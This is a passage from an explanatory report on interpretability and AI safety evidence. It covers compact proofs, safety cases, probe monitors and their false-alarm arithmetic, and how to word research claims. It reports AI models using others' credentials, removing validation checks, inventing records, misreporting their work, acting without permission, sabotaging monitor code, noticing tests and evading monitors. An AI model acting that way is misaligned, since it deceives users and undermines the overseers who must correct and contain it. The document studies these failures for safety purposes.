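The models find the largest number by attending to it most and copying what they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. At that ratio, the 63 in the list 62, 62, 63, 62 would still get 53 percent of the attention. The order of the list hardly matters. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

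The proof can use this structure to check fewer cases. Attention computes a weighted average, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can't interfere with the right answer more than the worse of the two would alone. In the list 5, 20, 63, 11, the final 11 needs separate treatment because the model gives its answer from that position. If the model is right on 5, 5, 63, 11 and on 20, 20, 63, 11 for every order of the first three numbers, it must also be right on the original list. The program therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the final number and one other. There are at most $64^3$ = 262,144 of these, each with a few variants. For each combination, the program assumes the worst possible order.

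This "cubic" proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. The models get most or all of the other 4.7 percent of lists right too, but the program can't confirm this.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Because attention rises so steeply, numbers well below the largest have little influence, so the program can replace them all with the worst case among them. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the list as wrong. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which saves work but can combine worst cases that never occur together.

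Suppose one part of the model contributes 10 when some number $y$ is 0 and nothing when $y$ is 1, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. If the researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on $y$, they can add its average for each $y$ to the first part before looking for the minimum. This gives 10 again. In the real models, this trick doubled the guarantee at about the same cost:

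| Proof | Operations | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with two simplified matrices | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder error limits | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

A guarantee of 0.0003 percent covers about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is true but useless.

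Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, because a shorter description leaves out more of what the model does. But an accurate explanation still helped. Some strategies replace the matrix that determines attention with a simple pattern in which only the size of the attended number matters. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose matrix was closer to that pattern. A good explanation should therefore give a tight guarantee from a short proof, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods.

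The cubic proof also worked on longer lists. For models trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 percent, in under two minutes. Brute force was infeasible, so the researchers could only estimate the true accuracies by sampling.

### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues name one main obstacle to scaling this up. Describing the main pattern in each of the model's matrices leaves a small, apparently random remainder. In practice, these remainders mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but a proof can't rely on that and has to allow for the worst combination. A thousand random errors of plus or minus 0.01 typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case they add up to 10.

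When the researchers simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became vacuous. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices together, but that made the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

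They suggest settling for the typical case instead of the worst one. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, is pursuing this idea. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes "heuristic explanations" as a way around the problems of formal proof and links to a draft of one for the same kind of model. A heuristic explanation would give an estimate, with no guarantee that the true value isn't worse. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) sets a practical target of estimating a model's loss without running it on samples, at least as accurately as sampling would for the same amount of computation.

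Understanding a network completely is hard even when the network is tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for complete understanding. According to *AlgZoo*, the largest model that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Their standard is higher than that of Gross and colleagues, because a bound can be useful even if it leaves parts of the model unexplained.

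### An explanation that fits half the networks

Proofs can also show which networks an explanation fits. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the networks trained to combine two shuffles of five cards. Earlier researchers had disagreed over whether these networks multiply matrices or use cosets.

Their explanation draws on both accounts. In the simplest case, the network represents the cards as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle rearranges the vectors just as it rearranges the cards. The network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so at least 25. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons, which would explain why Chughtai and colleagues had found it less often.

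The proof starts by building an idealized network that follows this explanation exactly. If the inputs are $x$ and $y$, its score for a candidate answer $z$ depends only on the combined shuffle

$$x^{-1}\, z\, y^{-1},$$

which leaves every card in place exactly when $z$ is right. The right answer's lead over the best wrong one is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and running the idealized network once is enough to find it. The program then limits how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must still choose the right answer. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the lead is large enough.

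On 100 trained networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The guarantee was at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and zero for roughly half. This split was not visible in the networks' accuracy, because on average they got essentially every pair right.

The researchers then looked inside the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a direction varied from pair to pair when it should have stayed the same. Among the 55 without either problem, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

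A program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. This doesn't refute the explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues admit that theirs may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. The swap of activation functions is therefore weaker evidence for cosets than it first appears.

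### Attempts to reach larger models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended this work to the MLPs of modular addition networks, which the original account of the networks' algorithm had left unexplained. In each project, researchers still had to work out a proof by hand for a particular task and type of model.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers. The method turns any crosscoder into a proof by limiting the error one layer at a time:

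$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference, and $e_l$ is the new error the layer adds. If every layer could double a difference, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors.

On a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, this gave useful limits within a single MLP layer but a vacuous one for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent, but also increased reconstruction error by 20 percent.

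Other researchers use neural network verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph's by at most a small amount. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave a verifier both a network and one of its circuits to see whether it could prove that their outputs stay close throughout such a region. They used small image-recognition networks and searched for circuits by removing one component at a time.

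When the search checked each removal only on sampled inputs, between 9.5 and 46.5 percent of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed close to the network throughout the region. Requiring a proof at each step raised this to 100 percent by design. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took from 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the sampling-based search.

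*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied verifiers to language models. For a given sentence, it considered a region containing the activations that result from replacing words with synonyms, and proved an upper bound on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the real activation. For GPT-2, the bound was fairly small in early layers and grew in later ones. Special training reduced it by about 90 percent for an SAE on layer 6, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21 percent of the time.

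Ladner and Althoff point out that stable features would not be enough, because an SAE that showed the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable. Their guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. Current verifiers can't follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so they built a separate region at each layer.

### What a valid proof leaves out

A guarantee of 95.3 percent for the largest-number task allows up to about 790,000 lists that the model gets wrong, and those lists could be common in practice. If users mostly entered them, the model could fail nearly every time. Gross and colleagues can recalculate the bound for another distribution of inputs because their programs check different groups of lists separately, but the new bound may be weak if the distribution is very different. They also have to specify the distribution, which is easy for lists of four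 numbers, but nobody can do it for everything that people might type into a chatbot.

The bound also applies only to one set of weights. Someone who retrains or fine-tunes the model has to run the program again, and the new bound may be zero, as it was for many of the shuffle networks. Even for the original models, the proof has a technical gap because it assumes exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can limit the effect of rounding, but they left that for later work.

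A researcher also has to choose what to prove. "Outputs the largest number" has an exact definition, and the theorem works for any other property that can be defined as precisely. Most of what people want from a safe AI system has no such definition. ARC's approach, which replaces proofs with estimates, has the same difficulty. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and its plan includes a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an outcome is. For the largest-number task, that function only has to compare the model's answer with the largest of four numbers.

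## Why research results and research code are not safety assurances

Even a proof that a model is right on 95 percent of its inputs can't show whether 95 percent is good enough. That depends on who uses the model and how much a wrong answer would harm them, which nobody can learn from the weights. Most interpretability results are less certain than a proof, and they don't answer these questions either.

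### The parts of a safety assurance

A safety assurance is a claim that a named system, in a given use, will cause a given harm no more often than some tolerable rate. The claim needs evidence and a person or organization that is accountable for it if it is wrong.

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies use safety cases to argue that their systems are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most capable AI systems, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

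It is fairer to also consider a study that began with a safety question, since nobody meant the IOI circuit as safety evidence. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) examines why training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found several "misaligned persona" features that were more active in models like this one. Pushing the activations along the direction of one of these features made the bad behavior more common, and pushing them the opposite way made it rarer.

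| Part of an assurance | IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Persona feature in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| System | One set of public weights | GPT-4o and fine-tuned versions of it |
| Use | None | Possible early warning during training |
| Harm | None | Misaligned answers on many subjects |
| Tolerable rate | None | None |
| Evidence | Patching and ablation | Feature activity and steering |
| Who answers for it | Nobody | Nobody |

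The GPT-4o study comes closer to a safety assurance, but OpenAI's claim that the work "could give us a path towards an early warning system" is still about future research.

Even in the first row, naming the model is not enough. People use a model through software that adds instructions, tools, filters and monitors, and any of these can change what the model does. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, warns that several models together, or one model inside a larger system, might trigger a catastrophe. Analyzing one network on bare prompts would miss these risks.

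Companies can define the harm fairly exactly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A researcher who wants to connect a logit difference to harm of that kind has to argue for each of the many steps between them, including what the model can do, who has access to it and which safeguards would have to fail.

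The tolerable failure rate is harder to justify, and even harder to check. Kasirzadeh, whose analysis concentrated on the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, found that developers lacked a rigorous justification for their numerical thresholds, and called for ways to hold them accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million uses takes about three million independent tests without a failure.

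### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026, two months after misaligned OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex behavior emerges at each new level of capability.

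The guidelines address several things that research papers usually omit. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They recommend live monitoring for misaligned actions, unalterable records of the agents' work, and repeated attempts to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model trains.

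They also make particular people responsible. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case and any incident response, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

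In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that everything on it, taken together, would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of thezvi's worries is about enumerating the remaining risks, presumably because a list leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. Interpretability isn't among the headings thezvi highlights, although a probe could serve as one of the monitors.

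*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes because it can't yet fully trust a model's alignment to prevent harm.

### Finding one mechanism and ruling out the rest

Finding a mechanism once shows that it exists. To show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, a researcher would have to rule out every form such a mechanism could take. In GPT-2 small, for example, finding the name mover heads did not rule out the backup heads.

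The gap is much wider in a large model. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reports that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He adds that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the search had found at most about 3 percent of them. If one of those billion concepts represented an intention to deceive, and the search were equally likely to find any concept, it would have about a 97 percent chance of missing that one. Researchers can look harder for the concepts they worry about, so the real odds should be better, but nobody knows by how much.

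Behavioral tests can't prove that a model has no faults either. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every possible environment. Some serious failures may also be too rare to turn up in ordinary use, so OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for them. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that were in their way, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When the agents find nothing, OpenAI learns only that this particular search, with this much computing power, found no failures.

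The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", so it now prefers problems that don't require high-confidence explanations. For example, if a model inserts a security vulnerability into the code that monitors it, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, because scheming would call for a much more drastic response. Google DeepMind calls the aim "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", meaning that researchers have to gather evidence about one action, not prove that the model would never scheme.

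The team hopes to show when a model was not scheming as well as when it was, and the former is harder. Finding confused reasoning behind the vulnerability makes scheming a less likely explanation, but a second influence could have pushed the model the same way. Still, ruling that out for one action is much easier than ruling it out for every action the model might take.

A developer can also act on evidence of a fault without fully explaining it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Those faults were enough to stop the release, but if the tests had found none, OpenAI would still have needed some reason to think they would have found any that mattered.

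### What a 95 percent detector catches

A probe that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm looks more like safety equipment than a circuit diagram does. Google DeepMind suggests probes as a first layer of monitoring for scheming, deception and sabotage, because they reuse the model's own calculations and so add very little computation.

Suppose that a probe catches 95 percent of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of good ones, and that one case in 10,000 is bad. A million cases would then divide as follows:

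| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is 0.94 percent. If $s$ is the share of bad cases caught, $f$ the share of good cases that set off an alarm, and $p$ the share of all cases that are bad, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

The result depends heavily on $p$. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, 99 percent of the same probe's alarms would be real. The drop from 99 percent to 0.94 percent comes entirely from bad cases being rarer. For half the alarms to be real when one case in 10,000 is bad, the probe could raise a false alarm on only about one good case in 10,500.

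The probe would still be useful. Only about one in 198,000 cases without an alarm would be bad, compared with one in 10,000 among all cases. Each alarm could also go through a slower and more expensive check. If that check kept 90 percent of the real alarms and 2 percent of the false ones, about 86 real and 200 false alarms would remain, so 30 percent would be real. It would also wrongly dismiss nine or ten real alarms. Google DeepMind proposes a similar approach, in which investigator agents examine whatever a cheaper monitor has flagged.

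All of this assumes that the probe's 95 percent detection rate holds where people use it. Suppose a researcher measured that rate on one small model. The researcher can't simply apply the same probe to a larger model, because the probe takes a vector of a particular length in which each direction has a meaning specific to the small model. The researcher can reuse the training method, but has to train a new probe on the larger model's activations, and nobody knows that probe's detection rate until they measure it.

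If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, a lower detection rate would have these effects on the same million cases:

| Detection rate | Caught | Missed | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 10,094 | 0.94% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 10,079 | 0.79% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 10,049 | 0.50% |

If the probe catches 50 percent of bad cases instead of 95 percent, it misses ten times as many but raises only 45 fewer alarms. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 by chance, so the people who respond to the alarms could easily fail to notice the drop. The false-alarm rate could change too, but they would probably notice a large increase.

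Even the original 95 percent detection rate would be uncertain. If it came from catching 95 of 100 bad cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 percent. Those cases were probably artificial, since collecting 100 real ones would require searching about a million cases by some other method. A probe that learned to recognize staged deception may miss real deception.

### What research code lacks

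The code behind such a probe may be a notebook that trains it, prints "95 percent" and stops. That is enough for a research prototype, which only has to show that an idea can work. Anyone who wants to rely on the probe needs several further things:

- Tested operating conditions. Users have to know the models, languages, text lengths and kinds of bad behavior for which the rates hold. Long texts, for example, can cause serious problems for probes, according to Google DeepMind, although some designs handle them well.
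- Version control for the model and the threshold as well as the code. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, and so may a new default in the library that extracts them, as happened with TransformerLens.
- Failure monitoring. If the probe crashes or reads the wrong layer, the result may simply be that no alarm goes off. Someone has to feed it known bad cases regularly to check that it still responds.
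- Maintenance. A graduate student who has moved on to another project can't be expected to fix a dependency that broke overnight.
- Independent validation, by people who didn't build the probe, using cases that its builders didn't choose.

Keeping track of the threshold matters because an update to the model can shift the probe's scores. Suppose that the scores of good and bad cases form two bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold gives the 95 percent detection rate and 1 percent false alarm rate above. If an update then lowers every score by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, false alarms fall from 9,999 to about 2,400, while missed cases rise from 5 to about 13. The people answering the alarms would get about three quarters fewer of them and might mistake the update for an improvement.

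Old test cases can also become less useful when the model changes. OpenAI has found that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A validation report on last year's model may therefore overstate how well the same tests work on this year's, even if the code is unchanged.

Research code can develop into a working tool. Google DeepMind cites a study by Cunningham and colleagues in which monitors built on a model's internals worked well for detecting misuse of frontier models. But this takes extra work that publishing a paper doesn't require.

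A repository's license does not indicate whether anyone has tested the code. Many open-source licenses provide the software "as is", without a warranty. This clause limits the publisher's legal liability, and it accompanies both carefully tested software and abandoned notebooks. It does not specify which models or inputs a scientific result applies to, so the researchers have to state that separately.

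### Interpretability in system cards

Developers publish system cards describing how they tested their models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes one of the better uses of interpretability so far. The model's misalignment rate was 0 percent on a standard evaluation, but it could often detect that it was being tested. When researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

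Interpretability therefore gave the researchers a reason to trust a reassuring number less, and they didn't need to understand the rest of the model to find it. The 8 percent figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Subtracting a direction may affect more than one thing, so interpreting the rise requires a control that subtracts unrelated directions. The figure also comes from only one model, one evaluation and one strength of intervention.

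Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is, so removing that awareness won't necessarily reveal worse behavior. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

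OpenAI says the system cards for GPT-6.2 include tests of whether agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions, carry out unauthorized requests from other agents or break OpenAI's rules for model behavior. Evaluators can judge all of these from what the model does. OpenAI does not list interpretability among its three approaches to measuring alignment, which are fixed tests, observation during training and real use, and searches by auditor agents.

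OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehavior and that its own researchers may not use a model the way other people do. It also warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. If that is true of tests on a company's previous flagship model, a circuit found in GPT-2 small is even weaker evidence about a new model.

### The dispute over interpretability as safety evidence

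Amodei, who is among the most optimistic about where interpretability could lead, wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it much as doctors use MRI, scanning a model, treating the problem and scanning again. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

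Amodei's best argument for scanning a model's internals is that behavior is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would try to behave well when watched. He compares relying on behavior to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. This is a good reason to want a scan, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can build one. Amodei also called the practice too undeveloped for governments to mandate, since it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

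He also describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging evidence that the tools can help diagnose real problems, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. A harder test would include some models without a planted flaw and count how often the teams reported a flaw that wasn't there or concluded that a flawed model had none.

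Scanning a model again after retraining can also mislead, because developers who keep training until the scan comes back clean may end up with a model whose problems the scan can't detect. Scans would need a safeguard like the one in OpenAI's guidelines for chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The Indian Express reports that, under those guidelines, the automated graders that score a model in training should not have access to that reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the monitors.

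AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability is probably a mistaken approach. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. Compressing the weights that far loses the edge cases, which is often where the risks are. The essay also describes past disappointments. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but researchers found in 2020 that the maps barely changed when they set some of the model's layers to random values. In another study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset.

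The point about compression is a strong objection to using an explanation as an assurance about a whole model. The IOI sentences about kisses and necklaces are edge cases of this kind. The objection is weaker for narrower uses, because an explanation of why one model inserted one vulnerability doesn't have to summarize terabytes of weights.

The track record is also more mixed than the essay suggests. The essay calls the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent", partly because sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A month after the essay appeared, OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find the persona features in GPT-4o. The method may work well for some tasks and badly for others, so neither result settles whether it is worth the money.

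The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and which the essay's author helped develop. This approach may well be more useful, but a detector built this way would still need measured detection and false-alarm rates, and someone to maintain it.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes a position between these two. They expect interpretability to strengthen other safety methods because its errors should differ from those of the other methods, but they don't think it is a "silver bullet" that will make AI safe by itself. How much it adds depends on how much the errors differ. Suppose a monitor reading the model's written reasoning misses 10 of every 100 bad cases and a probe misses 5. If the misses are independent, both will miss about 1 bad case in 200. If the probe fails only on cases that the monitor also misses, the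 two together will miss 5 in 100, no better than the probe alone. Anyone who wants to count the probe as an extra layer of protection has to measure this overlap on the system in question.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the damage. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

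The team at Google DeepMind has also changed how it judges its work. It now tests methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems researchers expect in future ones. One task is to change what a model learns from fine-tuning without changing the training data, for example to keep a model trained on bad advice in one area from becoming misaligned in general. The team insists on comparing any method with the obvious alternative, in this case getting better data. This is an improvement over judging an explanation by how well it reconstructs activations, because it is easier to see when a method fails.

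A method can also succeed on the proxy and fail at what the proxy stands for, especially after researchers have spent months improving its score. OpenAI checked one of its proxies by comparing test results with real use. Researchers can't yet make this comparison for a probe meant to catch sabotage by a more capable future model. They can only check whether success on the proxy predicts success against failures that current models already produce.

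## How to state a result with the scope its evidence supports

A small study can be worth publishing even if it isn't evidence that any system is safe, provided it claims no more than it tested. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a project that is a convenient example because its task has known intermediate steps and some of its results didn't hold up. The blog post gives few numbers, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about transformers.

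### One addition model

The model is a transformer with 599,296 parameters and three layers of four attention heads each. It learned to add three-digit numbers. In 457 + 368, the ones add to 15, so the answer ends in 5 and a 1 carries to the tens. The tens then make 12, which leaves a 2 and another carry, and the answer is 825. Anyone who studies the model's internals therefore knows which digits and carries to look for.

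The post's first experiment used linear probes. On held-out problems, they decoded the output digits perfectly at the positions just before the model writes them, and the carries almost perfectly.

Both results are weaker than they sound. A transformer's last step is itself a linear classifier, so if the model adds correctly, a linear probe on its final vector should also find the right digit. The model never has to output the carries, but a probe may be able to compute them from the digits. If the activations contain both ones digits, the probe can weight each digit by its value and check whether the total is above 9.5. It could do this even if the model never calculated a carry, so a probe needs an untrained network as a control.

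The author then patched activations from one addition problem into another. For example, 452 + 361 = 813 has no carry from the ones to the tens, while 457 + 368 = 825 does. If a head passes that carry to the tens, copying its activation from the second problem into the first should change 813 to 823, and copying the other way should change 825 to 815. Copying from 459 + 368, which has the same carry but a different last digit, should leave 825 unchanged.

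The author's protocol required effects in both directions, no change to unrelated digits of the answer, and controls. Some attention components passed. The author then froze the list of candidates and tested them on untouched data. Some passed again, but others that had closely matched the arithmetic on the original problems failed on the new ones.

### Five strengths of claim

The project's findings could be worded at any of five strengths:

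| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the project have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The carry is decodable from the activations | A probe that works on held-out problems | Yes |
| A component has a causal effect on these problems | Patching in both directions, with controls | Yes |
| The effect holds on held-out problems | The same test on untouched data, with the component chosen beforehand | Yes, for some components |
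| The effect recurs across seeds | The share of retrained models that pass, with an interval | Not reported |
| The effect holds in other models | The same test on other architectures and sizes | Not reported |

At most, the project supports the claim that patching certain components in this one model changes particular digits on new problems. The author agrees and explicitly doesn't claim to have found "the circuit for addition".

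*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) supports a claim further down the table, on a similar task. It covers 49 small trained models and uses ablation to check how they handle carrying and borrowing. This is much better evidence that the mechanism recurs, but only among small models trained for arithmetic. The paper also surveyed 180 public language models and found that only 7 percent could add reliably, so it isn't safe to assume that a typical language model contains the same circuit.

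A project can also have evidence for a claim far down the table without having it for every claim above. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied calculations that go wrong because a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. All five models they tested in full usually settled on the sign in the last quarter of their layers. Subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out calculus problems in Llama-3.3-70B, and worked less reliably in three other models. It did almost nothing in Phi-4, apparently because about 15 layers all write the sign. The claim about where the sign appears therefore holds in five models, but the claim about how to change it holds in only four.

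### Matching the wording to the causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels:

- Association: does A go together with B?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

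Evidence for one claim doesn't by itself support a stronger one. A successful probe supports "the carry is decodable from this layer", but not "this layer computes the carry". Patching can support "changing this head's output changes the tens digit on the problems we tested", but not "this head is the carry mechanism", because another head might do the same job.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching can't establish counterfactual claims without a further model of how the variables interact. That seems too strict for questions about a raw activation, because researchers can rerun a deterministic network on the same input with only that activation changed and observe the result. The objection does hold for a concept such as "the carry", since patching the activation that encodes it may also change other information.

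One study collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. A language model, with some human checking, classified the method and wording of each claim. The wording of 53.5 percent of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

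That percentage is uncertain. When seven language models repeated the classification with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 percent. The result also depends heavily on how a few verbs are classified. The study's coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist at the end of the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as an association, so under the checklist a probing paper can properly use the word. Hedges such as "may encode" also didn't lower a claim's level. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures the risk of misreading and shouldn't be used to call the findings untrustworthy.

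In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to list the assumptions behind a paper's causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For example, researchers who use patching usually assume that it doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway. A large effect on the output can't confirm this, because the effect might travel along that pathway.

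The addition model is small enough to test a related assumption, that no other set of heads can perform the task. Its 12 heads form only 4,095 non-empty sets, so a researcher could ablate each set.

Lin and Liu report that in two audits, one of 10 papers and one of 30, no paper had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The larger audit is weak evidence, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details and so couldn't tell what sections a paper had. In the smaller audit, Lin and Liu searched the main texts and found that six of the ten papers partly discussed their assumptions. Lin and Liu's proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because readers need to know what a causal claim assumes however many papers already tell them.

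### What each practice buys and what it costs

Seven practices help a small study support a stronger claim. They come here roughly in order of how much they add.

Fixing hypotheses before the confirmation test stops a researcher from adjusting the claim to fit the result. Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose their layers, sign direction and criteria for success. They committed these choices to git, a version-control system, before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 checks, 23 passed, and they also reported the six that did not.

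Software can enforce a frozen plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study from outside interpretability, the command that starts an experiment runs only if the protocol exactly matches the committed version. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) describes a data loader that opens the test set only after the plan is committed. A private git history doesn't prove when the plan was written, since anyone can set a commit's date by hand, so it helps to post the plan publicly before the test.

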